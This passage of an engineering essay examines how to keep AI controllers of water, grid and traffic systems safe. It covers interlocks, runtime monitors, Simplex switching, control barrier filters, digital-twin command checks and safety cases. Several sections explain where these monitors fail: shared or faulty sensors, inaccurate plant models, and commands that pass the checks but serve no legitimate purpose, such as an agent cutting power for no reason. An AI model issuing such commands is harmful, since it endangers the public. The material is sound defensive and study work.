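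Frequent errors also make testing nearly useless. With one unsafe command a year, monthly tests would raise the 155 years to about 1,400. With one a day, they would raise the 57 years only to 59, because the next unsafe command comes long before the next test. The interlock's grade also falls, because a protection that must act more than once a year is graded by failures per hour, and two per million hours is SIL 1. An operator who replaces a steady conventional controller with an erratic AI may therefore need a better interlock to stay as safe as before. Winther and Fredriksen partly allow for this, since their design starts from a control system that does not trigger the safety function more often than is acceptable.

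Whether one accident per plant every 57 years is tolerable depends on how much harm an accident does and how many plants there are. A company with 57 such plants would expect about one accident a year.

### When the AI and the interlock share a sensor

The calculation assumes that unsafe commands and interlock failures have nothing to do with each other. A shared sensor removes that assumption.

If a dosing model that is given correct readings orders a dangerous overdose once in ten years, and the interlock above fails independently of it, there should be less than one accident in 1,100 years. Suppose instead that both use the same chlorine analyser, which accounts for 1.5 of the interlock's 2 dangerous failures per million hours, each time by reading far too low. A single false reading then causes the model to order an overdose and prevents the interlock from stopping it. These analyser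 failures happen 0.013 times a year. Including the few cases in which the model errs while the interlock has failed for another reason, there is one accident in about 75 years, some 15 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

Yearly tests barely help, because a model that recalculates every few minutes acts on the false reading almost at once. A more accurate model does not help, because the model is already responding correctly to the analyser's reading. The remedy is to give the interlock its own analyser, ideally one that works on a different principle, because two identical analysers in the same dirty water can foul in the same way.

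Sharing sensors between an AI and a safety shutdown does less damage if the AI only advises. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a confined space, the AI estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts where the gas will collect, so that operators can act. A conventional emergency shutdown uses the same sensors as the AI and automatically closes the valves when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4 percent. A dead sensor could disable both, but it would not cause a leak, so an accident would still require a leak to occur while the sensor was dead.

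### AI inside a safety function and beside one

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

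TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function, which is the action that keeps equipment in a safe state or brings it there:

| Usage level | Where the AI is used |
|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automated decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Only in developing such a system, with B1 for functions that can make automated decisions |
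| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

It also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not sufficient for Class II technology unless engineers also use extra methods. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

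Level and class together determine what an engineer can do. At level D, the concepts in existing standards are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning in service. At levels A to C, the model must finish learning before it enters service, and there is no accepted way to use a Class III model. A neural network that is unacceptable inside a shutdown system could therefore be acceptable beside it. This is close to Winther and Fredriksen's distinction and gives their position some official support.

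But the line between levels C and D is a problem for this view. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often that system has to act. A dosing model whose bad commands set off an interlock raises that rate. On this reading, most AI that commands equipment belongs at level C, where an opaque model may have no accepted route. The arithmetic above supports this stricter reading, because the demand rate changes how much protection the interlock provides.

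Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen forecaster at level D because the shutdown works without it. But the forecaster is meant to let operators act before the shutdown is needed, which would lower the demand rate. Level D is still defensible, because a failed forecaster puts no more demands on the shutdown than having no forecaster would. Level D is harder to defend for a model that gives commands, since its failures can create new demands.

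Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be used inside the protection itself only "in rare cases". Engineers would then need extra steps that existing standards do not cover, such as analysing the risks the AI introduces and continuously checking for drift in its input data. They see more use for AI assistants in the work around safety systems, such as classifying equipment failures. But if an assistant wrongly labels dangerous failures as harmless, the engineers' figure of two per million hours will be too low. They will then test the interlock too rarely, which weakens it even though the AI is not part of it.

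ISO and IEC are writing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. According to the German standards body DIN's project notice, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and for AI as a design tool. The British standards body BSI reports that a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is drafting the series. The reason given in the proposal is that existing standards do not comprehensively address AI, which BSI says makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology.

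According to Flehmig and colleagues, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in October 2026. Its project record shows that the comment period on Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to require compliance with documents of this kind in practice. They also describe how the specification could become a European standard that manufacturers use to show compliance with EU law. For now, an engineer who puts a conventional interlock around an AI controller can apply IEC 61508 to the interlock, but no international requirements cover the combination.

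### Shutdowns that cut off the service

The most practical objection is that these protections interrupt services people depend on. Some shutdowns are spurious, caused by a fault in the protection when there is no danger. Others respond to a bad command.

When the monitor switches a junction's traffic signals to flashing, they stay that way until someone resets them on site. Ghena and colleagues point out that an attacker who can trigger this state remotely could disable lights faster than technicians can restore them. An AI that coordinates a city's signals could cause the same disruption by accident. The Michigan agency runs just under a hundred signals. If one faulty update set off every monitor and each visit took half an hour, two crews would need about 25 hours to restore them all. No junction would show conflicting greens during that time, but traffic would delay ambulances for about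 a day.

A well-tried way to avoid spurious shutdowns is to install three channels and let the protection act only when at least two agree. One faulty channel can then neither shut the plant down nor keep the protection from working. If three channels like the one above failed independently, the probability of failure on demand would drop from 0.009 to about 0.0003. Their failures are never entirely independent, because the same technician may calibrate all three wrongly. If a tenth of the failures affect all three at once, the probability is about 0.001, roughly an eighth of that for a single channel. However, a small water supplier may not be able to afford three sets of equipment.

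Voting does not prevent shutdowns that the AI's own commands provoke. Winther and Fredriksen propose keeping the old control logic as a fallback for these cases. In every control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the old logic to control the next cycle. If the plant drifts towards a trip, the old logic takes over before the trip occurs. The interlock still protects the plant whichever controller is in use, so a fault in the monitor can make the plant less reliable but not less safe. The operator has to maintain two controllers and show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the interlock. Switching in time is easiest in processes that change slowly, such as the level of a reservoir.

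Flehmig and colleagues instead propose a forecaster that is meant to warn operators early enough to deal with a leak before the emergency shutdown, which they describe as costly and disruptive. But they trained and tested it on experiments in an open-ended channel, because no open dataset exists for the room on a ship where it would be used.

The choice of safe state also makes a large difference. The Texas transport department's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red in every direction when a conflict monitor has switched signals to flashing. Drivers stop and take turns, so traffic keeps moving slowly. At the Michigan junction, the main road got flashing yellow and the side road flashing red, which moves more traffic but relies on drivers from the side road to judge the gaps. Both arrangements preserve some service. A chlorine pump has no equivalent, because stopping it leaves the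 town with undisinfected water or only what is in its tanks. Designers can reduce shutdowns by setting the trip point higher, but this allows larger overdoses.

### Harms that no single limit captures

An interlock needs something to measure, a threshold and a safe state, and many harms in public services cannot be defined in those terms. For example, the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet blocks certain combinations of lights, but it allows the controller to hold red in all directions indefinitely or to give greens too short for anyone to use. These states do not endanger the cars at the junction, but they can stop an ambulance from getting through, which no equipment in the cabinet measures.

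Even a simple physical limit can fail to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design above protective devices. A small dosing pump is an example of such design, since it cannot deliver a huge dose and has no sensor that can fail. In the chlorine example from Seqwater, the right pump rate was 75 litres an hour for a water flow of 1,100 litres a second. A pump that can deliver at most 150 litres an hour limits the dose to about 4 milligrams per litre at that flow. But if demand falls overnight to a quarter of that flow, the same pump can add 16 milligrams per litre. The danger depends on the ratio of chlorine to water, so the protection has to measure both.

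Interlocks can combine conditions. Grid engineers, for example, wire breakers so that one cannot open while another is open. But a district with 20 switchable lines has over a million possible arrangements, and which of them are dangerous depends on the load at the time. Nobody can build a hard-wired circuit that accounts for all of this, although software that models the grid could check each command.

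One way out is to change the surroundings until a simple measurement is enough. Automatic train protection works partly because a train can move only along its track and the signalling system keeps count of which sections are occupied, neither of which is true of city streets. Another is to limit the energy available for harm. Cutting a vehicle's top speed from 50 to 20 kilometres an hour reduces its energy in a crash by a factor of about six, and a governor can enforce that limit without recognising pedestrians. A lighter drone does less damage when it falls. These limits are dependable, but they make the machine less useful. A fire engine limited to 20 kilometres an hour, for example, would be too slow for emergencies. TR 5469 describes a related problem with simple limits on what an AI may output. If they are too tight, the AI behaves like the limiter, and the operator gains nothing from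 having it.

The view is weakest where safety depends on recognising things. A simple switch cannot detect a child stepping off a kerb, so a car has to do that from camera images or similar data. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving, and that it can easily end up performing safety functions there. They write that "we are stuck" if engineers cannot assure the AI to the necessary level.

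## The view that software should check every command first

A fixed limit on a chlorine pump does not change with the state of the plant, so it can allow a pumping rate that is safe by day but overdoses the water at night. Supporters of runtime assurance therefore want a trusted program between the AI and the equipment. The program reads the current state of the plant, predicts the effect of each command, and passes, blocks or corrects the command.

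Like the hardware view, this one lets operators use an AI they do not fully understand, because engineers verify the checking program instead of the AI. The program can also act earlier and more gently than an interlock. For example, it might reduce a pump's flow long before an interlock would stop the pump, so the service continues.

### A complex controller and a simple one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

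In a simple example of this approach, a fast, complicated program sorts a list and a short piece of code checks the result. If the result is wrong, a slow, simple program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, even if the fast program is unreliable. A water plant is harder to protect because an overflow can't be undone after it is detected. The check has to predict the overflow early enough for the simple program to take over and prevent it.

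*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex system. The high-performance controller may be complex and adaptive, and needs no guarantees. The high-assurance controller keeps the system stable and safe, possibly with worse performance. A decision module monitors the system's state and the proposed actions, and selects which controller is in charge. In a waterworks, the high-performance controller might be an AI model that fills a storage tank when electricity is cheap. The high-assurance controller might be a few lines of conventional code that open the inlet when the tank is low and close it when the tank is nearly full.

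Most of the engineering goes into the rule for switching. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep learning, notes that engineers have to write this rule anew for each use. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the main constraint on the rule as the need to know the states from which the simple controller can still recover. If engineers make this set of states too small, the simple controller takes over needlessly and the AI is of little use, while too large a set makes it take over too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends, as one way to determine the set, computing during operation which states the controlled system could reach in the near future.

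### An aviation standard for untrusted software

The standards body ASTM International has adapted this architecture for unmanned aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269. The standard applies to any function that developers have not built to aviation's usual assurance rules, including machine learning. It surrounds that function with four trusted components. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch passes on the output that the monitor selects.

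The standard uses an outer boundary, called the predefined bound, and an inner boundary, called the trigger threshold. Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 50 square metres and a rim at 5 metres, which is the predefined bound. The AI pumps in 0.08 cubic metres a second and the town draws 0.03, so the level rises by (0.08 − 0.03) ÷ 50 = 0.001 metres, or one millimetre, each second. If it takes two minutes to notice the problem, switch controllers and close the inlet, the level can rise another 12 centimetres, so the trigger threshold must be 4.88 metres or lower. A stronger pump or a slower valve would require a lower threshold. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the completed recovery.

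If the level crosses the inner boundary, the recovery function may bring it back and return control to the AI, or it may keep the tank safe but be unable to return control. If the level crosses the outer boundary, the whole system has failed under the standard.

A coverage rule limits the AI to states in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. Designers have to fill any gap in this coverage or keep the AI out of it. This rule is demanding for public services. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow but doesn't help when a tank is running dry, so the waterworks would also need a recovery function that can keep the town supplied.

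The standard also warns against "chattering", or rapid switching between controllers. If the tank's AI regained control at 4.87 metres, it might push the level back to 4.88 within seconds. A lower return point, such as 4.5 metres, would prevent this.

ASTM's worked example is a ground collision avoidance system, a version of which the US Air Force uses on its F-16s. The system takes control when a crash is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and then hands control back. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. This reverses the arrangement that supporters of human command favour, in which a person checks the machine.

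Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, explain that the trusted components need the same level of assurance as the function they bound would otherwise have needed. Much as with safety integrity levels, a more serious hazard requires more rigorous development. Runtime assurance therefore requires equally strong proof of safety, but for a smaller program. Developers can then update the AI with little or no recertification, which was one aim of the 2021 edition. At the time, aviation authorities had no accepted guidance for certifying such aircraft. A later US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assessed runtime assurance among other methods and still found uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence.

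### A filter on a water tank

Handing control to a backup is drastic if a small correction would be enough. A control barrier function is a way to find the smallest sufficient correction. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early account of using one to filter commands.

The engineer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. For the tank, *h* is the headroom, or the distance from the water surface to the rim:

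h = 5 − level

It isn't enough to intervene when *h* reaches zero, because the tank is full by then. The filter instead limits how fast the headroom may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The engineer also chooses the factor α. If α is 0.001 per second, the headroom may shrink by at most a thousandth of its current value each second. The allowed rate falls as the headroom shrinks, and reaches zero when no headroom remains.

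To turn this into a limit on the pump, note that the headroom shrinks as fast as the level rises, which is the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area. The condition becomes (inflow − outflow) ÷ area ≤ α × h, or:

inflow ≤ outflow + area × α × h

At a level of 4.8 metres, the headroom is 0.2 metres, so the highest permitted inflow is:

0.03 + 50 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.04 cubic metres per second

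If the AI requests 0.08, the filter cuts the flow to 0.04, the closest permitted value. A request for 0.035 would pass unchanged. Without the filter, the tank would overflow in 200 seconds. If the AI keeps asking for too much, the filter makes the headroom halve about every 12 minutes, so it never reaches zero. The safe set is "forward-invariant", meaning a system that starts inside it stays there. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses a filter of the same form, with the same kind of constant factor.

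The factor determines how early the filter intervenes. With a factor of 0.001, it starts to reduce a request for 0.08 when the level reaches 4 metres, and with 0.01 it starts at 4.9 metres. A lower factor leaves more time for delays that aren't in the formula, such as a slow valve, but the top of the tank fills more slowly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems in which engineers adjust a single parameter of this kind.

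The tank is an easy case because the command directly sets how fast the level changes. A car's brakes directly change its speed and change its position only as a result, so a filter that keeps the car behind a stop line needs a more elaborate function. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) surveys the extensions for such cases. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work on putting these filters on a test version of the F-16.

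Sometimes the equipment cannot carry out any command that the filter would permit. If the tank's pump delivers at least 0.05 cubic metres a second whenever it runs, and the plant cannot stop it at short notice, the filter cannot reduce the flow to 0.04. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety limits and what the actuators can do. For a class of simple systems, they derive tests that engineers can run in advance to find the states in which the filter will always have a safe command available. A plant that could leave those states also needs a fallback for when the filter has no safe command.

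### The same tank with a faulty sensor

If the level sensor reads 0.2 metres low, it reports 4.8 metres when the tank is full to the rim. The filter does the same calculation as before, correctly, but for a tank with 20 centimetres to spare, and allows 0.04 cubic metres a second to flow in. Only 0.03 leaves through the outlet, so ten litres a second, or 36 cubic metres an hour, run over the side for as long as the AI asks for that much water.

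ASTM's input manager should look for such faults by checking measurements against each other, for example by comparing the change in level with the difference between inflow and outflow. But a sensor that always reads 20 centimetres low still reports changes correctly, so this check detects no fault while the tank is filling. It detects the fault only after the water has reached the rim, when the reading stops rising even though more water is flowing in than out. A second level sensor would reveal the error sooner.

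Engineers can also allow for the largest sensor error they expect. If the filter uses a limit of 4.8 metres, a sensor that reads up to 0.2 metres low cannot cause an overflow. This margin reduces usable storage by ten cubic metres, or about five and a half minutes of supply to the town.

### Checking commands on a digital copy of the grid

A filter can reduce a flow, but it can't adjust a command to open a breaker, because a breaker is either open or closed. For such all-or-nothing commands, engineers can use a shield, which blocks any action that would break a safety rule or lead to a state where breaking one is unavoidable. For a district with two power lines, the rule might be never to open one line while the other is out of service. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a "safety chip" that translates users'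 safety rules into formal logic and blocks any action that would break them.

Writing out all the rules is impractical for a grid with millions of possible arrangements. A program can instead try each command on a digital copy of the grid just before it takes effect. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested this method on the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid with 14 connection points (buses), five generators and 20 lines.

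In this design, a language model can propose four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, cut power to some customers (load shedding), or do nothing. It has no credentials for the equipment. TwinGridShield first checks that the command has a valid form. Then it applies the command to a copy of the current grid state and calculates the resulting power flows. It releases the command only if the whole grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limits, and load shedding stays within set budgets. Otherwise it withholds the command, and a human operator or a separately certified controller receives a list of the limits the command would have broken.

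This check would catch the order from the first section that opens the last line into a district, because the result is an island.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside the safe set, on three assumptions:

1. Every request to the equipment goes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only released commands.
3. The digital copy exactly predicts the quantities that the safety limits refer to.

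The proof is only a few lines long because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. A utility can work towards the first two assumptions with careful access control, but the third is never exactly true of a real grid.

The experiment had 1,000 trials, each with different loads. Rafy configured a random source, rather than a language model, to propose the commands. In 500 trials that represented an agent under attack, the source picked an unsafe command with a probability of 0.84 and produced 421 unsafe proposals. Checking only the form of the commands would have released all 421, a filter that screened text for warning signs released 210, and TwinGridShield released none. In the other 500 trials, the source picked an unsafe command with a probability of 0.06, and TwinGridShield again stopped every unsafe command. It blocked no safe command in either half, and 95 percent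 of its checks took less than half a millisecond.

The result is weaker than it looks, as Rafy acknowledges, because he used the same model of the grid to classify commands as unsafe and to determine which ones to release. Zero unsafe releases therefore shows only that the code applies its rule correctly. The 421 proposals do not show how often a language model would give unsafe commands, because Rafy chose that probability.

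A second experiment is more informative. TwinGridShield kept its original model, but Rafy judged safety using a grid with different loads or weaker lines. The table gives the share of truly unsafe commands that TwinGridShield released:

| Size of the error | Loads differ randomly, by up to this much | All line ratings are lower than modelled, by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
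| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

A 5 percent error in the ratings did more damage than load errors of up to 20 percent. Random load errors partly cancel out, while ratings that are all too high make every check too lenient. Ratings could plausibly all be too high at once, since overhead lines can carry less power on a hot, still day and the same weather affects many lines.

The test grid is also simplified. Rafy assigned the line ratings for the experiment, and the model leaves out voltage limits and failures that spread from line to line. It considers one command at a time and doesn't test whether the grid could survive a further fault. TwinGridShield could therefore approve opening one of the two lines into a district while the other is working, even though a single fault would then cut the district off. Grid operators normally plan for such faults, and Rafy lists this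 kind of analysis as future work.

### How good the plant model has to be

The faulty sensor and the wrong line ratings support the general objection that a runtime check guarantees safety only for the plant described in its model. If the real plant differs from the model, the guarantee may not hold, and the check's output may not show that anything is wrong.

One reply is that every protection relies on some model of the plant. A trip that shuts a vessel down at ten bar, for example, assumes that the vessel can withstand that pressure. But an engineer can test that single assumption in an afternoon, whereas TwinGridShield relies on the rating of every line and the load at every bus. The operator accepts these extra assumptions to get a check that adapts to the state of the grid.

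A better reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact if engineers know how wrong it can be. Wabersich and colleagues show that their filter keeps a system within its limits as long as disturbances stay below a stated bound. In Rafy's second experiment, a check that assumed ratings 20 percent lower would have blocked every command that the weaker lines made unsafe, but also some safe commands whenever the lines were at full strength. Safety then depends on whether the bound is right, which is easier to establish than an exact model but still needs evidence.

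Such a bound is easier to find for some systems than for others. A water tank is relatively easy to model because water is conserved, the tank's area does not change, and staff can calibrate its sensors. The physics of a power grid is also well understood, but ratings vary with the weather and loads vary with what customers do. Chlorine is harder to model because it reacts with whatever is in the water. Nobody has a comparable model of a street full of pedestrians, so runtime checks can offer much less protection there.

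The AI and the plant model may also be wrong at the same time. If a utility fits both to the same three years of data, an unusual flood will be new to both, and the check may approve a command it should stop. A model based on physical laws is less exposed to this problem. In an assessment described in *GURU* (2026), the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. *GURU* also describes software faults that affect every identical copy as the main concern about shared failures in digital nuclear controls. Three identical copies of a filter would therefore not protect against a mistake in its code, and the usual defence is to use different designs.

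An operator can also keep an interlock underneath the filter. The interlock in the previous section allowed one accident in 57 years when the AI gave one unsafe command a day. If a filter missed 5.63 percent of those commands, as TwinGridShield did with the largest load errors, the interlock would have to act about 21 times a year instead of 365, so it would interrupt the service far less often. But the time between accidents would rise only to about 60 years, because with 21 unsafe commands a year getting past the filter, one would still arrive soon after the interlock failed. If the filter missed only one in a thousand, the time between accidents would be about 350 years. These figures assume that the filter and the interlock fail independently. A moderately good filter is therefore useful mainly for keeping the service running, while a very good one also makes accidents much rarer.

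### Commands that are physically safe but wrong

A command can pass every physical check and still be one that nobody wanted. TwinGridShield would let an agent cut power to a neighbourhood for no reason, as long as the cut stayed within the load-shedding budget. Rafy notes that checking a command's consequences does not show whether its purpose is legitimate.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of checks can cover everything that makes an agent's action safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. The paper proposes three layers. The user layer checks a plan against instructions and policy before the agent acts. The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether engineers have certified the agent for current conditions. The functional layer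 controls movement from moment to moment, for example with control barrier functions.

Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The user layer rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours. The operational layer blocks one room because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm. In a waterworks, the three layers might check, in turn, whether an agent has permission to change the chlorine dose, whether the river is in a condition the dosing limits were designed for, and whether the next pump command keeps the dose within those limits.

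Each layer's guarantee is a probability, and it relies on the layer before it having worked. With illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the chance that all three work is at least:

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This holds regardless of how the failures are related. The estimate improves if the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the operational layer then works with a probability of 0.94 and the functional layer with 0.96, so the probability that all three layers work is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. At least one layer would still fail in about one task in seven, though not every failure would hurt someone. A weak layer is also hard to make up for. If the operational layer's probability falls to 0.75, the lower bound drops to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

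The claim that three layers are "structurally required" depends partly on definitions. A single program could run all the checks at the right times, but Bensalem and colleagues would count that program as three layers with hidden boundaries. Their point about timing is more useful. Approving an agent's plan in the morning cannot replace checking each command in the afternoon, because the river may have changed by then.

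They also acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities properly. Standard statistical methods don't apply because each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, and replacing the language model means measuring again. The tank filter is different because its guarantee stays the same whichever AI makes the requests. Checks that depend more on interpreting what people meant are less like that filter.

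### Language models as slow supervisors

Du and Chan recommend fitting a language model into this scheme as a slow supervisor that changes targets, limits or settings every few seconds or minutes. A fast conventional controller, which engineers can verify, then controls the equipment. In the tank example, the language model would choose tonight's target level and the fast controller would run the pump.

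Du and Chan sort existing systems by how close the language model is to the equipment. Guarantees are strongest for models that only help with design, for example by writing PLC code that engineers verify before use. Supervisory models come next, because the inner controller keeps its guarantees and a filter can check each new setting. Guarantees are weakest where the model issues the actions itself. In one study they cite, GPT-4o controlled the climate in a greenhouse with live plants.

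This arrangement lets engineers reuse existing control theory. A slow answer from the language model acts like a delay in a control network. A failed request resembles a lost message, after which the controller keeps the last setting. A wrong answer acts as a disturbance, and the whole system remains stable if the model's errors stay below the size of disturbance that the inner loop can tolerate.

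Du and Chan call the second condition the most important open problem in the field, because nobody can yet put a general bound on a language model's errors. A model can be confident and wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. A safety filter partly avoids the problem because it limits the effect of an error of any size. Du and Chan also recommend running a digital copy alongside the plant to test proposals before they are carried out, much as TwinGridShield does.

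Practice appears to lag behind this advice. Rafy reviewed four earlier power-grid systems that use language models and can carry out actions. Three have no reported explicit check on the physical consequences of each command, and the fourth uses a test environment that is itself based on a language model.

Even a good check may not protect against missing commands. If a supervisor stops responding while demand rises, the tank may slowly drain because the inflow stays at its last setting. A gate such as TwinGridShield cannot help, because it acts only when it receives a proposed command. A filter that runs continuously and enforces a minimum tank level could raise the inflow, as could the simple controller in a Simplex system.

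## The view that the AI system itself must be shown to be safe

Interlocks and runtime checks offer little protection on a street full of pedestrians, because a separate program that could judge whether a car is driving dangerously would need much the same abilities as the AI driving it. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that engineers must show that such an AI behaves safely before anyone relies on it. They accept interlocks and runtime checks only as parts of a larger safety argument that also covers the AI.

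This argument usually takes the form of a safety case. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator then had to explain why its own platform was safe, whereas previously it had to follow detailed rules.

### The parts of a safety case, and a short example

A safety case begins with a claim, a statement about safety that could turn out to be false. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and operating records, and the argument is the reasoning from this evidence to the claim. Assumptions are statements taken for granted in the argument, such as that a sensor is correctly calibrated. The stated operating conditions limit where and when the claim applies. For driverless cars, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which might be dry city streets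 with speed limits up to 35 miles an hour.

Suppose a water company wants an AI model to set the chlorine dose at a plant on a river. It claims that the model's doses will cause unsafe water to leave the plant no more than once in 50 years, in any state of the river, including floods. For two years, the company has run the model alongside its operators, who kept setting the dose themselves. The company divides its claim into three smaller ones:

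| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary river water, the model orders a dangerous dose less than twice a year | No dangerous dose in two years | The river and plant stay much as they were | Yes |
| A separate trip, with its own chlorine analyser, fails no more than once in 100 times | Failure data for its parts, yearly tests | The trip shares nothing with the model | Yes |
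| In a flood, the model's dose still disinfects the water | Good doses in two floods | Other floods resemble these two | No |

The first two claims together cover ordinary water. If there are fewer than two dangerous doses a year and the trip misses at most one in 100 of them, there will be fewer than 0.02 accidents a year, or fewer than one every 50 years.

Floods need their own claim because dirt particles can shield microbes from chlorine. The trip's analyser could then show a normal chlorine level in water that is unsafe to drink, so the trip offers no protection and safety depends on the chlorine dose and the treatment before it. Two floods handled well are far too few to rely on, because a model that mishandled three floods out of four would still get two in a row right about 6 percent of the time.

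The company could gather more evidence, for example by running the model on records of older floods and testing its doses in a laboratory. But it would need 29 floods without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the model mishandles fewer than one in ten. It could instead exclude floods from the model's operating conditions and have an operator set the dose whenever the river turns muddy. It would then have to show that its instruments detect muddy water in time and that an operator is always available, which is much easier to test.

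This shortage of evidence about rare conditions is common. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, who all work on safety at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025) that companies have plenty of data on normal operation but little on incidents.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products including driverless cars, in 2020. The standard requires a safety case for the whole product, covering its hardware, software, maintenance and the people around it. It doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a number of test miles. Much of the text is lists of topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, such as how the vehicle behaves when a sensor is dirty or a pedestrian does something unusual.

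UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If a developer claims that its car detects pedestrians at least 50 metres away, an indicator could count late detections in service. Too many late detections would show that the claim is false, even if nobody had been hurt, and the developer would have to correct the car or the safety case. The standard also requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team, although the assessor may work for the same company.

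AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It covers a single machine learning component, such as the part of a car that recognises pedestrians, and provides a template for the argument at each of six stages:

1. Developers establish what the component must do to keep the whole system safe, and in which conditions.
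2. They turn this into requirements they can test, such as detecting a person at a crossing from 50 metres, including at dusk and in rain.
3. They collect data and justify it as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A set of pictures with hardly any wheelchair users would fail on balance.
4. They train the model and explain their choice of design.
5. They check it against the requirements, using data that the people who trained it have not seen.
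6. They install it in the full system, test it there, and plan how to detect conditions it was not built for.

The result is a safety argument for the component that forms part of the safety case for the whole car. Developers have to derive a passing score from the hazard, since AMLAS does not set one. A model that can cause a fatal crash therefore needs better results than one that adjusts the cabin temperature.

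### Why evidence about machine learning is hard to get

The National Academies describe five properties of machine learning that make it difficult to show that an AI system is safe. A trained model's outputs are approximate, and a low error rate on training data does not guarantee a low one in service. Engineers cannot trust a model on inputs unlike its training data, and with camera images it is hard even to define what the training data covers. Models have trouble recognising unfamiliar inputs. Their internal workings are too obscure to inspect for gaps. Finally, tiny deliberate changes to an image can cause gross errors. In one example, an image recognition network labelled a picture of a school bus an ostrich after changes that people could not see.

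These properties mainly affect the third and fifth stages of AMLAS. A developer can show that its data includes the things someone thought of, such as dusk, rain and wheelchairs, but cannot list everything that might appear on a street.

The National Academies also note that a 5 percent error rate counted as excellent on a well-known image recognition benchmark, while critical subsystems can be required to have failure rates below one in a billion. They call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because a car can misread one picture without crashing. Its cameras take many pictures a second, and it may also have radar. But mistakes in successive pictures are not independent, since whatever hides a pedestrian in one will probably hide them in the next. The National Academies conclude that designers should expect perception to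 be uncertain and design the system to allow for it, for example by having a car slow down near an object it cannot identify.

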